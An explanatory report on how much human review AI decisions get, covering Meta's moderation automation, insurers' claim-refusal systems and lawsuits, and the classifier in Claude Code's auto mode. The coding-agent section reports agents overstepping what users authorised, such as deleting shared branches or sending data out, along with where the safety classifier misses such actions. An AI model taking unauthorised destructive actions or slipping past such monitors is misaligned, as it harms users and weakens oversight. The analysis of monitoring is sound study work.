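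If Meta reaches 90% automation for a type of content, people will decide at most 10,000 of every 100,000 requests, where they once decided all of them. They may review harder posts and decide more carefully, and Meta says its experts will continue to train and evaluate the systems. But unless the company also has people label a random sample of the automated cases, the next model will have fewer human examples to learn from, drawn from a narrower range of posts.

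Staff told the Financial Times that Meta lacked adequate performance measures for such a fast rollout. Heise reports that Meta rejected this claim. Around the same time, Meta told employees to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A new model can give the same post a different confidence score, so a different set of posts may reach human reviewers even if the thresholds stay the same.

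### Checking the claim of 13% fewer mistakes

Meta's main defence rests on two averages from its tests since March 2026, in which language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and found 10% more actual violations. If both figures hold, the models remove fewer harmless posts and miss fewer violating ones. Suppose reviewers find 7,000 of 10,000 violating posts and wrongly remove 1,000 harmless ones, making 4,000 errors in all. A model that matched Meta's figures would find 7,700 and wrongly remove 870, making 3,170 errors. On those numbers, using reviewers instead of the model would leave up 700 more violating posts and remove 130 more harmless ones.

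Employees who spoke to The Guardian in November 2026, however, complained that the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts it should leave alone (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. The employees also said that users now find it harder to get mistaken removals fixed, even if they know someone at the company. Meta replied with the same figures of 13% and 10%, which it attributed to its latest tests, and said that people can appeal.

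The employees could be right even if Meta's average is accurate. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistaken removals, 900 in widely used languages and 100 in others. If the model makes 20% fewer in the first group (720) and 50% more in the second (150), the total is 870. That is exactly 13% fewer overall, but people who post in the less common languages are much worse off. The employees' evidence is also biased, because people inside the company hear about failures more often than about posts the software handled correctly, and staff facing layoffs have reasons to doubt their replacement.

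An AI that makes fewer mistakes than people can still leave more of them uncorrected if a smaller share is reversed. If people wrongly remove 1,000 posts and the platform later restores 40% of them, 600 errors remain. If the AI wrongly removes 870 and the platform restores 20%, 696 remain. In this example, the AI leaves fewer errors than people only if the platform restores more than about 31% of the posts the AI wrongly removed. If "13% fewer" refers to mistakes per decision, the total also depends on how many decisions the AI makes. With 50% more decisions than people made, it would make about 30% more mistakes.

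To check the claim, outsiders would first need to know where the test posts came from. The result would mean something different for a random sample of all posts, a sample of the review queue and a sample of appealed removals. If Meta drew the posts from the queue, the result shows how the models compare with reviewers on posts that earlier software flagged, but provides very little evidence about posts it did not flag.

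They would also need to know who decided the correct answers. Meta cannot have used the reviewers' original decisions, since the reviewers would then have scored 100%. Specialists who label each post without seeing either decision would be fair judges. If they see the AI's answer first, automation bias could lead them to accept its mistakes as correct. And if they decide the same way as the appeal reviewers whose decisions trained the model, the test will partly reward the model for copying those reviewers.

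Meta would also have to publish the number of mistaken removals and missed violations by people and by AI on the same posts, broken down by language and type of violation, and name the model and thresholds it tested. By June it had told staff to switch from Gemini to Muse Spark, so the percentages it gave then, and repeated in November, could describe either model. Such an audit would be affordable. If people's removals are wrong 10% of the time, a 13% reduction brings the rate to 8.7%. Checking about 8,000 removals by people and 8,000 by the AI would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Separate results for each language would require a sample of that size in each.

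The chairs of the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, made a similar request within days of the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in neglected languages and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. They urged Meta to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) so that the public can see how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. They also called for regular performance audits and for people to use the findings to retrain the models. If auditors chose posts at random, the audits would also provide labels for posts that never enter the review queue.

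### What European law requires platforms to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to publish some of this. Their transparency reports must describe how they use automation in moderation and give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. This should make it easier to spot a failure in Maltese or Estonian that an overall average would hide. Platforms must also report how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed.

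The Act does not specify how to calculate an error rate, and the choice of method can change the rate many times over. Suppose software removes 100,000 posts, 6,000 of them harmless, and the platform restores 500 after complaints.

| How the platform samples | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals after complaints, divided by all automated removals | 0.5% | Mistakes that nobody complained about or that the complaint process failed to correct |
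| Independent labels for a random sample of automated removals | About 6% | Violations that the software left up |
| Independent labels for a random sample of all posts | Depends on the posts left up | Very little, but rare violations need a huge sample |

A platform could publish either figure as its error rate, so readers who compare two platforms without checking the method might prefer the less accurate platform. The first figure also falls if appealing becomes harder, since appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody contests.

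The Act requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. With limited exceptions, platforms must also give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post or reduce its visibility, including whether they used automation to reach the decision. A secret shadow-ban would therefore generally break the law. A user who receives the statement can complain, which can bring a mistake to a person's attention.

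Platforms send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission, which researchers can search for automated decisions. But platforms file a statement only when they impose a restriction, so the database has no entry for a coded threat that the software scored at 5% and left up. A platform that raised its removal threshold would file fewer statements. Under the Act, approved researchers can also request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. With a random sample of posts left up, they could label posts that the platform's reviewers never saw.

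## Insurance claims: when only refusals or appeals reach a person

Many insurers let software approve claims alone but require a person to review any refusal, regardless of the software's confidence in either decision. This report calls that arrangement one-way routing. Allianz uses it for spoiled-food claims in Australia.

A wrongful refusal harms the patient, who may be left with a large bill or without treatment. A wrongful approval harms the insurer, which pays the claim but can protect itself by writing better software. Under the earlier cost rule, refusals deserve more review if wrongly refusing a claim does more harm than wrongly approving one.

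When people review only refusals or appeals, their overrides can only turn refusals into approvals. Suppose software processes 100,000 claims, and reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful refusals it proposes and none of the correct ones. The insurer then makes the software more lenient, so it approves 4,000 borderline claims it would previously have refused.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals proposed and reviewed | 10,000 | 6,000 |
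| Proposed refusals that are wrong | 1,500 | 300 |
| Overrides | 1,200 | 240 |
| Override rate per reviewed case | 12% | 4% |
| Override rate per decision | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| Wrongful refusals that stand | 300 | 60 |
| Wrongful approvals | 1,800 | 4,600 |

Both override rates fall by at least two-thirds, although the software now makes 4,900 errors instead of 3,300. Patients benefit because fewer wrongful refusals stand, but whoever funds the plan pays for more wrongful approvals. The reviewers' records would not show this increase, because reviewers never see those approvals.

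The override rate also depends on what reviewers do with the refusals. If they had signed all 10,000 in the first column without reading them, the rate would have been zero and 1,500 wrongful refusals would have stood. The insurer could still have accurately reported that a person signed every refusal.

### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, built a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", more than a decade ago. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna staff drew up a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which each would be covered. Software checks the codes on a claim against the list and approves the claim automatically if they match. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

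The former employees said medical directors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, which is roughly two months of full-time work for 75 doctors.

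PxDx has no confidence score, so its list of procedures serves as the escalation threshold. Adding a procedure to the list moves some claims from automatic approval to the refusal queue. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage that it had always paid for without review. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about \$2.4 million, or roughly \$135 per refused claim, and then added the test.

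Before PxDx, a nurse and a medical director had to examine each such refusal. This could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team created the system, told ProPublica that it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". The cost rule assumes that reviews are meant to catch the software's errors. According to the former employees, the doctors who signed the refusals caught almost none, and Cigna valued their signatures because they let the refusals go ahead.

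Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

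The dispute depends partly on whether the codes contain enough information to decide a claim. If a policy covers a test only for certain conditions and the patient has none of them, reading the file would rarely change the answer, and a quick review might be adequate. Muney defended the list as a cheap way for Cigna to identify claims it had a right to refuse. But a patient's file can contain a good reason for a test even when the diagnosis code doesn't show one.

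Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the \$350 blood test, which confirmed the deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided that it had been medically necessary. The case shows that an appeal can uphold a mistaken refusal, and Cigna's statistics would have counted that first appeal in the system's favour. Journalists selected this single case, so it isn't evidence of how often PxDx was wrong.

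The published figures on Cigna's PxDx system are too incomplete to calculate its override rate. The spreadsheets that ProPublica saw listed how many claims each doctor had refused, but not how many proposed refusals a doctor had declined to sign. ProPublica also could not determine what share of claims the system approved automatically.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and in March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge disagreed, writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted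 with the plain language of the plan.

That ruling came before trial, when a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so it doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money.

Three of the six original plaintiffs had no PxDx complaint. Cigna swore that it sends a particular letter after every PxDx refusal and had sent none to these three, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that insurers sometimes deny that an algorithm handled a plaintiff's claim, which can be difficult to disprove. Only the insurer can see how a claim was routed, so a patient may not know whether a refusal came from software, a doctor or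 both.

A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked for a 29 October deadline for the patients' request to represent a wider class of Cigna members. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar class action over PxDx under way in Connecticut shares witnesses with this one.

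### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Unlike PxDx, which checks whether a bill matches a list, nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, developed the tool for patients who need a nursing facility, rehabilitation or help at home after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth used it for Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people.

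The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that the company used the tool in place of medical professionals to refuse care that patients' own doctors had judged necessary. The families called this "overriding" the doctors, but in this report an override would be a UnitedHealth employee rejecting the tool's estimate. They also alleged that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and relied on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing. They repeated the 90% allegation in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024).

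A naviHealth spokesperson replied that the lawsuit had no merit and that the company did not use the model to make coverage determinations, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. If that is right, the model only gave staff an estimate, and they made the decisions. But STAT, a health news site, reported in November 2023 that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the model predicted, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. A target like this would produce a very low override rate whether or not the predictions were accurate.

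A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 10.9% of requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. According to NFP, an insurance broker, the report found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in refusals among the largest insurers. A higher refusal rate is a reason to investigate, but it could result from more wrongful refusals, fewer wrongful approvals or a different mix of requests.

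Only two claims in the lawsuit survive, both based on the insurance contract, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). The remaining dispute is whether the company broke a promise that clinicians would make the decisions. That focus helped the plaintiffs get documents, as the lawyers Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*. In March 2026 a judge at least partly granted their requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

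On 1 September, the judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence that courts may not second-guess prices a company has filed with regulators. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and required the parties to propose new dates for the later stages. The court's previous timetable, set out in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class status and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

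The two lawsuits may never produce an error rate. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the UnitedHealth plaintiffs argue, among other things, that members overpaid for their plans because nH Predict replaced the review they had been promised. On that theory, even a member whose claim the tool judged correctly would have overpaid. The surviving claims against Cigna also concern how it made its decisions, and the patients could win them without showing how many refusals were wrong.

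### Why a 90% success rate is not a 90% error rate

The Hospitalist explains that the plaintiffs' 90% figure comes from refusals reversed after a challenge. Suppose both of the plaintiffs' numbers are accurate and an insurer refuses 100,000 requests. Patients appeal 200 refusals (0.2%) and win 180 of the appeals (90%). If every appeal was decided correctly, 180 of these 200 refusals were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has examined the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

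The appeals fit very different error rates, depending on who appeals:

| Share of all refusals that are wrong | Share of wrongful refusals appealed | Share of correct refusals appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 0.36% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The error rate is 90% only if patients with a good case and patients with a bad one are equally likely to appeal. That seems unlikely, because someone whose doctor calls a refusal absurd has more reason to appeal than someone whose doctor thinks the insurer has a point. For only 10% of refusals to be wrong, though, patients with a good case would have to be about 80 times as likely to appeal as those with a bad one.

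Selection can also keep strong cases from being appealed. Some people with the strongest cases are too ill to fill in forms, or die before a decision. Others lose too little money to bother. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that PxDx concentrated on tests costing a few hundred dollars and that the company knew many patients would pay rather than appeal. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. If patients appealed 5% of refusals and won every time, the other 95% would still stand, and an insurer could misleadingly present that as 95% accuracy.

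Government data on Medicare Advantage show how far the reversal rate on appeal can exceed the error rate among refusals generally. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2018 that patients and providers had appealed about 1% of refusals between 2014 and 2016, and that insurers had reversed 75% of those at the first stage. In 2022, the same office reported on a random sample of refusals from one week of June 2019. Its reviewers found that 13% of refused requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) met Medicare's coverage rules. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the years and types of refusal differ, and neither report gives separate figures for AI. Still, the gap is large, and a 13% error rate among refusals is itself a serious problem.

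A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the original decision was a mistake. In the *Joint Scheduling Report*, Cigna argued that its medical directors would reverse a refusal if someone supplied new information showing that a test was necessary. The refusal may have been reasonable given what the insurer had at the time. But the insurer could also have asked for the missing document before refusing, so whether the refusal counts as an error depends on what the software is supposed to do when information is missing.

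### Which disputes reach a decision

Legal scholars described this kind of selection long before insurers used AI. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, George Priest and Benjamin Klein (1984) argued that tried cases are neither a random nor a representative sample of all disputes, including those settled or dropped, because both sides choose whether to go to trial.

In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning. Let $P_p$ be the plaintiff's estimate and $P_d$ the defendant's, $J$ the amount at stake, $C$ the total cost of a trial and $S$ the total cost of settling. The case goes to trial only if

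$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}$$

If \$10,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides \$3,000 more than a settlement, they go to trial only when the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's estimate. Such large disagreements occur mostly in close cases, because in clear ones both sides can see who would win.

Two insurers can both lose 50% of trials even if one wrongly refused 85% of its disputed claims and the other only 15%. Suppose each has 1,000 disputes with patients. At the first insurer, the patient is clearly right in 800 and clearly wrong in 100. At the second, the patient is clearly right in 100 and clearly wrong in 800. The other 100 disputes at each insurer are close, with patients right in half of them. If the two sides settle or drop all the clear cases and take 40 of the close ones to trial,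 and patients win 20, both insurers have the same trial record.

Priest and Klein predicted that win rates would approach 50% if both sides had the same amount at stake and estimated their chances accurately. Insurance appeals don't meet these conditions. The patient alone decides whether to appeal, the insurer usually judges the first appeal itself, and the two sides don't bargain beforehand. Success rates of 75% or 90% therefore don't contradict the model. Its warning about selection still applies, because a change in an insurer's appeal success rate could come from its software or from who chose to appeal. Override rates for content moderation appeals are ambiguous for the same reason.

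### Laws that require a person to refuse

Before insurers' use of AI became a public issue, California already required a licensed physician or other competent health professional to make any refusal on medical grounds. The patients suing Cigna rely partly on that rule, section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, explicitly applies the rule to AI. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

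SB 1120 requires people to decide all medical refusals but lets insurers set the threshold for automatic approval. It sets no minimum time per case, and California's deadlines for answering requests, such as 72 hours in urgent cases, set only a maximum. The duty to consider a patient's history indirectly limits speed, because a reviewer cannot do that in 1.2 seconds. To enforce this duty, a regulator would need records of what the reviewer opened and for how long.

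Other states have since adopted similar rules with different wording:

- **Texas** has, since September 2025, barred the firms and insurers that review care from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Read literally, this might rule out software that proposes refusals for a doctor to sign. The state's insurance commissioner may inspect how they use such systems.
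- **Arizona** has, since July 2026, required a medical director to review each medical refusal individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing 50 at once would be hard to reconcile with that, but the law sets no number of minutes.

These laws have a large gap because federal law generally prevents states from applying their insurance rules to employers that pay their workers' health costs themselves, even if a company like Cigna administers the plan. Federal law also displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Federal rules for those plans require a physician or other suitable professional to review a medical refusal. In 2024, Medicare's administrators told insurers that an algorithm may assist with a decision, but that the decision must be based on the patient's individual circumstances and not only on a larger data set.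 That guidance directly addresses tools like nH Predict, but it too doesn't specify a review time or an escalation threshold.

The US government uses one-way routing in its own programme, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The six-year trial began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain services in traditional Medicare, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Only a licensed clinician may recommend against covering a service.

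The companies in Medicare's WISeR program earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to propose more refusals. Medicare adjusts their payments for the quality of their work, and providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. If a clinic adds one document and gets an approval, the company could record the result as a reversal or as a correct decision on a new request. The program's override rate would depend on that choice and on how many requests the software approves before a clinician sees them.

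### When a score is already the decision

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must offer human intervention and a chance to contest the result. The limits are stricter for health data.

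A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in case C-634/21, bears on whether a company can avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sends the score to banks. It argued that it only produced a score and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

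The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, a customer could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

Under this approach, a very low override rate can be evidence that software is making the decisions. But the evidence is ambiguous, because careful loan officers would also agree with nearly every low score if the cut-off were so low that almost everyone below it would default. Assessing how strongly a bank relies on a score would therefore require looking at borderline applicants, where an independent reviewer has some reason to disagree.

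Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. PxDx decisions would probably count as solely automated if the former employees are right that the doctors neither opened files nor used their medical judgement, but they might not if Cigna's description is accurate. The Act doesn't specify how long a person must spend on a case or what share of recommendations they must reject. A quota for rejections would be a bad idea, because reviewers could meet it by reversing correct decisions.

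Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to override them, understand their limits and stay alert to automation bias. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, and AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. It doesn't include private insurers' handling of claims, so a European equivalent of PxDx might fall outside Article 14. Article 14 doesn't set an escalation threshold or a minimum time for each review, even for the systems it covers.

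## Coding agents: which actions a person is asked to approve

A coding agent carries out a task as a series of small actions, such as reading files, editing them, running tests and fetching web pages. A permission prompt pauses the agent before one of these actions until the user allows or denies it. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) or use the network. If the agent's proposed action counts as the AI's decision, each denial is an override, and the override rate per reviewed case is the share of prompts that users deny.

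Users deny very few of the actions they are asked to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, put the share at 7%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 3% in August. Most prompts concern routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and neither figure proves neglect. But Anthropic suspects that many users approve prompts without reading them, a habit that security researchers call approval fatigue.

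Many users have also chosen to see fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

These shortcuts can do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions went through without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both problems.

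### How auto mode routes an action

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it as a preview on 24 March. From 14 August it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Anthropic's documentation from November extends that to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Each action goes through three steps until one of them settles it:

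1. The user's own rules can allow the action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores allow rules that are broad enough to let any program run, because those commands would otherwise skip the classifier.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, go ahead without review, with a few exceptions such as protected files. Users can check the edits afterwards with version control, software that records changes to code.
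3. The classifier reviews almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade the model to make a bad decision.

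The March version had more than 20 default rules for what to block, such as destroying data irreversibly or sending internal data outside. The classifier also judges whether the user authorised the action. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent began deleting branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

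Auto mode pauses and approval prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the prompted action. Users can't change these limits, which set an escalation threshold by the number of blocks rather than by a risk score. Three harmless commands wrongly blocked in a row therefore trigger a prompt, but a single blocked attempt to delete a production database doesn't if the agent then moves on.

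Some runs have no user to answer a prompt. In March, Anthropic's software ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so no person reviews anything.

### Tests on real actions

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions: 10,000 from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 generated attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

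| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (n = 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (n = 52) | Generated data leaks missed (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cuts wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff to interrupt legitimate work far less often.

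The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also misses overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later. Content platforms have the same selective-labels problem with unreported posts.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but each change did more harm than good. Anthropic also conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

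### Why blocked actions go back to the agent

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason so it can look for a safer way to continue. The user gets a notification and can approve the action for a retry, but the agent doesn't wait for an answer. Anthropic designed it this way because people use auto mode to leave agents working for hours, and an agent that had to wait for a response after every block could sit idle overnight.

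A queue of blocked actions would also consist mostly of false alarms if overreach is rare. Suppose 100,000 actions reach the classifier and 100 of them overreach. At the March error rates, the classifier would block 83 of those 100 and about 400 harmless actions, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes. Anthropic sends blocks to the agent, so a mistaken block makes the agent retry instead of interrupting a person.

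The limits of three blocks in a row and 20 in total are meant for an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Isolated mistakes by the classifier should rarely reach them. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, it would take about 5,000 such actions on average to produce 20 wrongful blocks. Three wrongful blocks in a row are more likely when the agent keeps retrying an action that the classifier misclassifies.

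An organisation could instead escalate actions by risk. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started building such a system but dropped it when auto mode came out, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). In his system, a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack.

Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At Gusto, a software company, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

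### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study directly comparing the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run, whether or not the tester approved it.

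Testers denied the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, from which the other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers to the classifier would have caught only six more commands. The testers denied about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so a person who checks commands the classifier allows may catch fewer than their usual rate suggests.

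The testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

The vendor ran this study on its own product and published it to justify a new default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they could not lose any of their files by making a mistake. Developers might read more carefully when their own work is at stake, or less carefully because nobody is evaluating them and they want to finish. Even if they caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still catch only 54%.

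The classifier's catch rate is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before the swap, some of the drop from 17% to 5% would reflect which testers remained rather than a change in their attention.

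A classifier may also catch a clearly dangerous command unrelated to the task more easily than real overreach, which often looks like a reasonable next step. The March version caught 83% of the real cases, although that sample was small and Anthropic has since changed the system. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, does this by switching out of auto mode and verifying each action by hand.

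Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions only, so if the pipeline flagged more harmless auto mode sessions, the auto mode figure would fall even if auto mode prevented no harm. Users also chose their mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier work.

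### Rare dangers and repeated prompts

Psychologists have found that people miss things more often when those things are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This happens partly because people give up sooner when they rarely find anything. They also demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, so they raise fewer false alarms but also find fewer targets.

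Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff challenged the finding in 2007. They argued that volunteers had fallen into a habit of answering "no" and often noticed their mistake just after pressing the key. When volunteers could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues then found that the effect persisted with simulated X-rays of luggage, even when people could correct their answers. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect among radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers in test mammograms slipped into ordinary breast screening, where cancer is rare, but 12% when they read the same images in a laboratory set where half showed cancer.

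If this carries over to AI triage, routing can change the catch rate, which the four-band example held at 80%. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and miss 30% of the errors. They make 35 correct overrides. If a triage system instead sends them only 100 decisions, including the same 50 errors, and they miss 12% of the errors, they make 44 correct overrides with 1% of the reviews. A real system would leave some errors out of the queue, but reviewers would still catch more than before if at least 40 of the 50 reached them.

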